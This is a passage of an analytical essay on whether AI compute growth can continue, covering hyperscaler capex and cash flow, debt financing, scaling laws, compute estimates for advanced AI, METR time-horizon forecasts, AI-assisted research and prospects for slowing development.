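Somewhat more than half of the recent growth in AI computing has come from spending, which has risen about 1.7-fold a year. The world economy grows only a few percent a year, and spending on one product can't outgrow it forever. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that AI capex would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output, in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If capex kept growing 70% a year and the economy grew 5% a year before inflation, AI would absorb everything the world produces after

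ln(100) / ln(1.70 / 1.05) ≈ 9.6 years

Growth in spending has to slow well before then. How soon depends on what the buyers can earn, borrow and raise from shareholders.

### From cash flow to debt

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capex by Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 and have told investors to expect more in 2027, when Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. Spending growth would still slow, because $1 trillion is only 37% more than the midpoint of the 2026 range. If chips kept the same share of capex and price-performance kept rising 49% a year, new capacity would roughly double in 2027 instead of growing 2.5-fold.

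Until recently these companies could easily pay for their data centers from operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investing. The investment bank Jefferies, as quoted in New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026), found that AI infrastructure took 41% of the big American cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2023 and projected 92% for 2026. In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the accounts of the same four companies and Oracle since the release of GPT-4. Capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. At those rates, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

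The results broadly confirmed this. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex, so it turns negative when a company spends more than it takes in. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays figures from the Financial Times, gives the following amounts for the third quarter:

| Company | Free cash flow | When Epoch AI's trends had capex overtaking cash flow |
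|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | Early 2027 |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |
| All four | −$26.1 billion | |

Oracle is not in the table, but according to Epoch AI's trends, its capex had already passed its cash flow by June. Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow turned negative sooner than the trends implied. One quarter is weak evidence, though, and Alphabet's results for the quarter included a European Commission fine and the cost of building up a stock of TPU systems to sell.

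The pattern is similar over a longer period. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies spent $496.7 billion on capex, almost all of the $498 billion they generated in operating cash flow, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on the Turkish finance site Hisse.net. A year earlier they had spent 64% of their operating cash flow. Cash flow rose 24%, almost exactly as Epoch AI projected, while capex rose 93%, much faster than its trend.

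All these companies still make large profits. Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever for the same quarter. Profit and cash differ because a company pays for a server at once but spreads its cost over the years it expects to use it, about six at Google. When spending on six-year equipment grows 70% a year, the charge against this year's profit is only

(1/6) × (1 + 1/1.7 + 1/1.7² + … + 1/1.7⁵) ≈ 39%

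of what the company spends this year. If spending then leveled off, the charge would keep rising for another five years until it matched spending. Profits therefore look healthiest while spending is accelerating.

The companies have found the extra money in several places. Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares in the first nine months of 2026, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025. Together with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, they sold $218 billion of bonds, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Alphabet also raised $85 billion by selling new shares, The Decoder reports. Some of the cost doesn't appear in capex yet. Meta owns only 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which should cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029.

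Borrowing can probably cover the gap between capex and operating cash flow for a year or two. Bank of America, quoted by LaC News24, expects capex of $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than operating cash flow. Companies this profitable can raise that much. But if capex kept growing 70% a year after that and cash flow 23%, the shortfall would reach about $750 billion in 2028 and $1.85 trillion in 2029.

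### The room left to OpenAI and Anthropic

For a while, the companies that train the leading models can expand their computing capacity faster than the world's total grows by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies. Josh You estimated in his May 2026 essay that the two together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025.

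The evidence for that range is fairly good for OpenAI and weaker for Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million, using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on an estimate of 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI, a competitor, gave its own investors. This implies 1.1 million to 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

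The two companies therefore had around 2.9 million chips. Buyers had received about 20 million by then, but many were not yet running. If a chip takes three months to install, about 16 million were running and the two companies used 18% of them. If installation takes six months, about 12 million were running and the two companies used nearly 25%.

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Josh You illustrates what happens if both companies keep up OpenAI's pace from a combined share of 20%:

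share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate of new capacity, the share would grow 1.6-fold a year instead of 1.33-fold and reach 80% in about three years, at the end of 2028.

They are unlikely to get that far, because Google and Meta need much of their own capacity and other customers hold long-term contracts. But Anthropic and OpenAI have already shown that they can outbid others. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from a rival developer, and OpenAI's president testified that the company would triple its spending on compute to $50 billion.

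Once the room runs out, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the whole industry to grow fourfold, and capex would have to rise by a factor of

4 / 1.49 ≈ 2.7

every year. Josh You assumed that price-performance improves by only about 30% a year, which would raise the factor to 3.1. He concluded that either the leading companies' compute growth will slow within a few years or AI will have to transform the economy.

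### Where the spending trends lead

The table below starts from $1 trillion of AI capex in 2027, the round figure in the same essay. It uses an assumed world output of $110 trillion in 2026, growing 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

| Year | Capex growing 70% a year | Share of world output | Capex growing 2.7-fold a year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion | 0.9% | $1.0 trillion | 0.9% |
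| 2028 | $1.7 trillion | 1.4% | $2.7 trillion | 2.2% |
| 2029 | $2.9 trillion | 2.3% | $7.3 trillion | 5.7% |
| 2030 | $4.9 trillion | 3.7% | $19.7 trillion | 15% |
| 2031 | $8.4 trillion | 5.9% | $53 trillion | 38% |
| 2032 | $14.2 trillion | 9.6% | $143 trillion | 97% |

Once the leading companies' share stops rising, their fourfold growth can't continue for more than a year or two, because by 2032 it would take nearly all of the world's output. The 70% path looks more plausible, at least until 2030. According to Epoch AI, American investment in computing infrastructure has already doubled as a share of the US economy, from 0.7% to 1.4% as of the first quarter of 2026.

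Even so, the 70% path adds up to $33 trillion of capital spending between 2027 and 2032. If all the equipment lasts six years and investors want 8% a year, about what lenders charge for the riskier AI projects, each dollar invested must return about 22 cents a year after running costs. By 2032 the equipment would have to earn more than $7 trillion a year. This estimate is somewhat high, since buildings last longer than servers. For comparison, OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $25 billion in February 2026 and Anthropic's passed $47 billion by May, both before running costs.

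### If spending stops growing

Flat spending would slow the growth of the compute stock much less than one might expect. Suppose new capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time. The stock is then the sum of this year's new capacity and ever smaller amounts from earlier years:

stock = new capacity × (1 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5² + …) = new capacity / 0.6

The latest year has therefore supplied 60% of the stock. Now let spending stay level after inflation while price-performance keeps rising 49% a year and owners retire no chips. Each year's purchases still provide 1.49 times as much capacity as those of the year before. With the stock at the start set to 1:

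| Years of flat spending | New capacity that year | Stock | Growth in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 2.5-fold |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.89 | 1.9-fold |
| 2 | 1.33 | 3.23 | 1.7-fold |
| 3 | 1.98 | 5.21 | 1.6-fold |

Growth then keeps falling toward 1.49-fold a year. After three years the world would have five times as much AI computing as at the start, compared with nearly 16 times as much under steady 2.5-fold annual growth. A millionfold increase would take about 33 years instead of 15.

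Level budgets therefore mean a long delay for the inevitability argument, but compute can keep growing as long as chips keep improving at the same rate. Given the sources of improvement chip makers have left, that rate may not last.

### Why buyers might keep spending

Customers are using the new data centers. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud revenue grew 39% at Amazon and 48% at Microsoft, and more than doubled at Google. Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply (quoted in Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Josh You wrote in May 2026 that rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% so far that year, which wouldn't happen if owners had many idle machines.

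But revenue is growing more slowly than the spending that supports it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects the cloud business to grow by just over 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. That would be very fast for a business with annual sales of $184 billion, but it is well below 70%. The cloud business's capex rose 102% in the year to the third quarter.

Lenders have been willing to bet on future revenue. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to the program. The largest part is $34.5 billion for Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover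 most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, which is repaid last.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the leading companies. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from smaller cloud companies, describes capital as the main bottleneck. Both may be right, since few smaller companies have a supplier like Broadcom willing to guarantee their debts. The guarantees also leave much of the risk inside the industry, because Broadcom would have to pay just as falling demand for AI chips was cutting its own sales.

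In the longer run, AI might pay for itself by making the whole economy grow faster. The table shows how large that effect would have to be. If world output grows 5% a year, capex on the 70% path reaches a tenth of output about five years after 2027. If AI raised growth to 10%, reaching that share would take only about half a year longer. With 30% growth, it would take about nine years. The world economy has never grown at close to 30% a year after inflation. AI able to do most skilled work might make that possible, but until it exists, less capable systems would have to bring in enough money to pay for the computers that are supposed to produce it.

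### Railways, telecoms and the case for a bust

Skeptics doubt that AI revenue will grow fast enough to pay for the infrastructure. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* cites an estimate by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that AI needed $600 billion in annual revenue to justify its infrastructure, when it was bringing in roughly $50 billion to $100 billion. Dubach adds that the cost of running models is falling so fast that today's chips could lose their value before their owners have finished paying for them. The revenue figures date from early 2026 and are now out of date. The rise in rental prices suggests that older chips have held their value so far, though that could change quickly if supply caught up with demand.

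Investors have become more nervous. Alphabet's shares lost almost 13% in one day after its third-quarter results, partly because its search business was growing more slowly. Oracle says its capital spending will peak in its current fiscal year and the next, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026) reports that Microsoft's backlog of signed contracts stopped growing in the same quarter, at $677 billion. But SpaceX plans to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027. Google has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, which makes a sudden stop in spending less likely but much more expensive if it happens.

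Britain's railway boom of the 1840s is one precedent. At its height in 1847, railway building took roughly 7% of the country's output. On the 70% path, AI capex would reach the same share of world output in about 2031. Railway shares had started falling in 1845 and lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Companies abandoned many planned lines but finished enough others to roughly triple the network between 1844 and 1850.

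The American telecom boom of the late 1990s ended more abruptly. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but a widely repeated claim that it was doubling every hundred days encouraged companies to borrow heavily to lay optical fiber. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers the money to buy their products, and when those customers failed, the makers lost both the loans and future orders. The industry's capital spending fell by about half in three years. Traffic kept growing and eventually filled much of the unused fiber.

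AI chips would be less useful after a bust than rails or fiber were, because they last only three to six years. Buildings and power connections would last longer, and later buyers could get them cheaply. Even so, the compute stock would probably keep growing through a bust like the one in telecom. If spending halved in one year and stayed there, while price-performance kept rising 49% a year and owners retired no chips, the first year would still add about three-quarters as much new capacity as the year before. The stock would grow about 1.45-fold that year and slightly faster after that.

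A bust might also slow the improvement of chips, since Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers pay for research and new factories out of current sales. If spending went flat rather than falling, and price-performance slowed to doubling every seven years, annual growth in the stock of computing power would drop from 2.5-fold to about 1.7-fold in the first year, 1.4-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third, eventually approaching 1.1-fold.

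## Whether more compute is enough to produce advanced AI

Training with more compute reliably produces a better model. It is much harder to say whether enough compute would produce advanced AI, because nobody knows how much is needed and most measures of progress don't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods.

### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power of training compute:

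loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

With an exponent this small, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much. Each further cut of the same percentage requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so compute has to grow exponentially for the loss to fall at a steady rate.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the law in 2022, in the paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla:

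loss = 1.69 + 406 / weights^0.34 + 411 / tokens^0.28

No model can get its loss below the constant 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms shrink as developers add weights to the model and tokens to its training data. If developers balance the two well, ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the loss above 1.69.

Neither formula predicts which abilities a model will gain. Suppose a task has n steps, a model fails each step with probability e, and a single failure ruins the whole task. Then

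chance of success = (1 − e)^n

If a model makes an error on 1% of steps and any error ruins the task, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises that to 90%, and lets the model complete a 1,000-step task 37% of the time. In this simple calculation, halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, so slow gains in accuracy can produce large gains in ability. But a language model's loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of it easy to predict. It can fall while the model gets no better at the few steps that determine whether a proof or an experiment works.

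### Estimates of the compute required

In a 2020 report, Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, reviewed several ways of estimating the brain's computing power. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's 1998 estimate, is enough to match the brain's performance. He put the chance that it would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. On paper, a single H100 reaches the lower figure, and Colossus 2, at about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, exceeds the higher one.

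Carlsmith's estimate assumes that someone already has the right software. Cotra's report was about the cost of finding it by training. The lowest of her biological comparisons, or anchors, started from the computation one brain does while growing up:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds (about 30 years) = 10^24 operations

Her highest anchor, about 10^41 operations, covered all the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution. She weighed these and several anchors in between, and arrived at a middle estimate of about 10^35 operations for the methods of 2020.

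The largest training runs now probably use around 10^27 operations. Developers no longer publish the number, but GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 in 2020, and Epoch AI finds that the trend in training compute among the five largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold since then. GPT-4's training had already used about 20 times as much computation as a human brain does while growing up, according to Cotra's lowest anchor, but GPT-4 wasn't advanced AI.

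That anchor was therefore too low for the methods developers actually use. It assumed that a machine would learn as efficiently as a child, who learns language from perhaps a hundred million words, whereas leading models train on trillions. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that the compute required depends on how much people know about building minds. A training run that fails to produce advanced AI gives a lower bound on the compute that the methods of its day require, but only a successful run could give an upper bound.

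Developers are still short of Cotra's middle estimate by a factor of about 100 million in raw compute. If better methods are counted as extra compute, at the rates in Scott Alexander's comparison, developers would reach it around 2032. Nobody knows whether the middle estimate will prove any more accurate than the lowest one.

### A model linking compute to time horizons

Another approach extrapolates from what AI systems can do instead of estimating the brain's computing power. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

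Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. They started from the fact that time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at constant rates from 2018 to 2025. They estimated research compute from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data, including final training runs and experiments but not the compute used to serve customers.

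Their model has two equations. Let Y be the time horizon, C training compute, E the compute used for experiments, and A a multiplier for the quality of methods, so that A × C is effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, more experiments make methods improve faster, and a positive β means good ideas get harder to find as methods improve.

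From the first equation, the growth rate of the time horizon is

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Dividing the second equation by A shows that methods improve at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which gives

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

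Whitfill and colleagues calculate that progress settles to this rate within months when compute is growing quickly. If training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute, the two results combine into

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Since Y and research compute have both grown at constant rates, ε must have been constant too. The time horizon is then proportional to a power of effective compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

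The historical data alone can't show that growth in compute caused time horizons to grow, because both rose steadily over the same years and compute growth never slowed enough to test the link. The causal link in the model comes from an assumption that only experiments drive improvements in methods. In a variant that adds human researchers, halving compute growth cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

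### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested the model's assumption that ε is constant. They used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size and training compute but use nearly the same methods. If ε is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute within each family, with the same slope in both.

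The data set had 30 points, covering about four orders of magnitude in compute. Most of the time horizons were estimates based on scores on other benchmarks, and the rest came from less careful measurements than usual on METR's own tasks. One shared slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark.

The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because all the Llama models trained on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to replace each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same loss, which raised R² to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so with methods unchanged, ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

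This is the most direct evidence in the study, because compute varies while methods hardly do. But 30 points from two families are a small sample, and they don't test whether experiments drive algorithmic progress. A curve that allows for diminishing returns also fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972.

### The forecast and what has happened since

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in September 2025, and assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute keeps growing at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Models would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. They would reach 80% reliability on one-month tasks seven years later than on the old trend. More demanding milestones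 are delayed longer because more of the growth they need falls in the slow years. With diminishing returns, even 50% reliability on one-week tasks would come seven years late, compared with two in the main forecast.

OpenAI has since increased its spending quickly. Tripling its compute budget to $50 billion in 2026 would, with better chips, give it more than four times as much new compute as the year before. In the trend the study used, OpenAI's research compute grew about 3.3-fold a year. Some of the extra compute will serve customers, and a larger budget in 2026 doesn't guarantee fast growth after 2028. But if growth slowed in 2030 instead of 2028, AI would reach one-month tasks on the old trend before the slowdown began.

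Time horizons have also grown faster than the study assumed. METR (2026) added longer tasks in January and revised the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. That is about 6.9-fold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at seven months per doubling. By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, the point above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. If time horizons kept doubling every 131 days from there, they would reach a working month around mid-2027.

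Under the study's proportional rule, research compute would also have needed to grow about 6.9-fold a year to produce this speed-up, but OpenAI's total compute grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Either each increase in compute now brings a larger gain than before, or something outside the study's model has helped.

Part of the speed-up may come from the way METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through this easy range between 2023 and early 2025. For longer tasks, difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time, so the easy range can't explain the later growth from about three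 and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to at least 16 hours the following spring.

### AI that helps to build AI

The model assumes that researchers are not an input to algorithmic progress, so it excludes the possibility that AI systems could make growth faster by doing researchers' work. By November 2026 there was evidence that AI systems do speed up algorithmic progress in this way.

METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, and the blogger Zvi quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and judged that Anthropic's use of AI in research probably accounted for most of the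 acceleration by October 2026.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. Researchers who get more done also want to run more experiments, so a company whose staff have AI assistance has good reason to buy more compute for research. His reply uses a model in which

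software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both research compute and effective labor doubles the pace of progress. With research compute fixed, the company would need about 3.5 times as much effective labor to double the pace. After allowing for growth in research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration at under half, compared with about 80% in METR's report. His argument concerns experiments, so it doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute.

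Anthropic employees' own estimates also suggest a bottleneck. Those who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. By Tadepalli's formula, 12 times the labor would speed up progress about 3.9-fold even with no extra compute, but the measured speed-up was about half that. Employees may have overestimated the benefit, and the newest model had been available for only part of the year, but a shortage of compute for experiments could also explain the gap.

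### Whether better methods depend on compute

Algorithmic progress can substitute for more chips if human or AI researchers can improve methods without more compute. But if they need ever larger experiments, a slowdown in compute growth also slows algorithmic progress.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports the view that algorithmic gains depend on compute. It measures gains by how much more compute an older method needs to match a newer one, and finds that the gains from some innovations grow with scale. Suppose two methods perform equally well at a small scale, but loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent 20% larger for the newer method. At a thousand times that scale, the older method needs about 4 times as much compute to match the newer one, and at a million times it needs about 16 times as much. Two such innovations accounted for 88% of the study's extrapolated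 gains from 2017 to 2023, measured in logarithms. One was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other was Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data.

On this account, some of the apparently steady progress in methods comes from developers using a few good ideas at larger scales. The calculation stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. The first of these reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has since risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Training compute for leading language models grew about fivefold a year throughout. The change in method therefore brought a large gain without faster growth in training compute, although reasoning models also use more compute when they answer.

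The dispute matters most if growth in compute slows. The table below shows how long it would take to close a millionfold shortfall if methods now improve threefold a year. That rate is close to the 3.5-fold that Whitfill and colleagues infer from time horizons, but their 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the years in the table are only illustrative.

| Annual growth in compute | Methods improve regardless of compute | Methods improve in proportion to compute growth |
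|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 7 years | 7 years |
| 1.41-fold (the pace of Moore's Law) | 10 years | 18 years |
| None | 13 years | Much longer, because progress keeps slowing |

If other advances can substitute for compute, advanced AI is more likely to arrive despite a stall in chip production or budgets, but the claim that growth in compute makes it inevitable is weaker. If those advances depend on compute, compute remains central to the argument and a stall would be much more damaging.

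The evidence suggests that AI progress depends on both compute and research labor. In a survey reported in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research staff said what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Researchers would therefore trade some compute for AI labor, but they still want most of their compute.

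### What current systems can do

Progress remains fastest where a computer can check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest tests of public models. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review account. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

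According to OpenAI's figures on its researchers' own work, AI agents improved rapidly between March and October 2026 but still did not complete most multi-hour research tasks on their own. The share they completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October therefore did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on tasks half as long.

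Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, adds that people still supplied most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved, which would affect the trend.

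Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. A common method of projecting METR's time horizons from capability scores gives tasks 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that, at 80% reliability, OpenAI's agents improved much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.

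METR expected a large gap because its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it times are new to each problem. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Naam notes that an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times. That would leave about a three- or fourfold gap to explain. His criticism weakens forecasts based on treating benchmark time horizons as a measure of real work more than it weakens the claim that AI is improving quickly.

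Tests at Epoch AI support the same conclusion. In November, Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Not even the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index met the standard it expects of an employee, and neither did the other four.

### LeCun's and Marcus's objections

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that larger language models won't reach human-level intelligence. He has argued that a model that writes one token after another can go wrong at every step, so its chance of staying correct falls exponentially with the length of the answer. This argument, which uses the formula given earlier for a chain of steps, assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake, but agents now run their code, read the error messages and try again. Time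 horizons grew from minutes to many hours in about three years, which would have been very unlikely if errors accumulated at a fixed rate.

His argument about data is stronger. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 10^14 bytes

A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, at about two bytes each, has received only a fifth as much data. LeCun concludes that machines must learn how the physical world works by observing it, using systems that predict the consequences of actions instead of the next word.

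Raw bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because each moment of vision closely resembles the one before, and people blind from birth develop normal intelligence without visual data. LeCun may still be right that text teaches too little about the physical world, which would matter most for robots. Advanced AI in the sense used here covers intellectual work, though some of that, such as designing machines, also requires a good grasp of physics. His alternative, training on video, also takes a great deal of compute. If he is right, the argument that advanced AI is inevitable depends on someone finding a new method as well as on more chips.

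In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued more broadly that scaling laws are observed patterns that may not continue, and that they measure how well a model predicts words, which is different from understanding. He expected networks to remain unreliable in unfamiliar situations unless developers combined them with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules.

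The title now looks wrong, because models have since improved enormously at coding and mathematics, but Marcus's doubts about scale alone have held up better. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had brought no very large jumps in capability. Progress was still somewhat faster than before, with METR's time horizon doubling about every 135 days that year. Much of the later gain in coding and mathematics came from training models on problems whose answers a program could check. Today's agents also run code and use other software tools, which makes them close to the hybrid systems Marcus recommended.

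His objection is now strongest for work that no program can check. According to Newsroom America's account, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and receives rewards for success, is hard to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. More compute allows more practice, but practice helps only if there is a way to tell good results from bad. Developers might solve this by training models to judge each other's work or to learn from experts' choices, but METR's November results suggest they hadn't yet done so.

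### Necessary and sufficient compute

There is good evidence that recent progress needed more compute. In the Llama and Qwen families, larger training runs gave longer time horizons with nearly the same methods, and some of the most valuable innovations bring large gains only at large scale. Using the methods found so far, today's developers could train much better models than GPT-3 with the compute of 2020, but probably nothing like the models of 2026. Much more efficient methods must be possible, since the brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from far less text than these models do.

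More compute is enough only if developers can reach advanced AI by adding compute without changing their methods. If time horizons rise with training compute as Whitfill and colleagues measured, going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 40,000 times as much compute, and more if returns diminish. The limits on electricity and chip efficiency described earlier might barely allow that increase. Even then, the resulting system would complete only half of the well-specified, mostly software tasks of that length, and it might not show good judgment on anything else.

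A more defensible claim is that growing compute will be enough if researchers keep finding ways to use it. The change from 6 to 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index came from one such discovery, and AI systems now do part of the search themselves. Advanced AI would then depend on people or machines discovering how to train good judgment as effectively as they now train coding, and we cannot tell from trends in computing power when that will happen.

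## Whether people could slow or stop it

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026 over safety and security concerns, but both still released stronger models before the year ended. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, yet Chinese developers have stayed within about a year of American ones. People can evidently slow AI down, but stopping it would be much harder, because everyone able to build advanced AI would have to hold back for as long as building it remained possible.

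### Competition

In 1993 Vernor Vinge gave competition as one reason he thought superhuman machines were inevitable. Fisher and Severini recount his argument that whoever built them first would gain so much that people would do anything to be first. A company that doesn't otherwise want such a machine may still build one because it expects a rival to.

A leading AI company that stopped alone for a year would probably lose its lead without delaying the technology much, because its competitors are close behind. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and that Chinese models seldom trail theirs by more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Epoch AI found a similar gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In October, the best of them performed about as well on cybersecurity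 tasks as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

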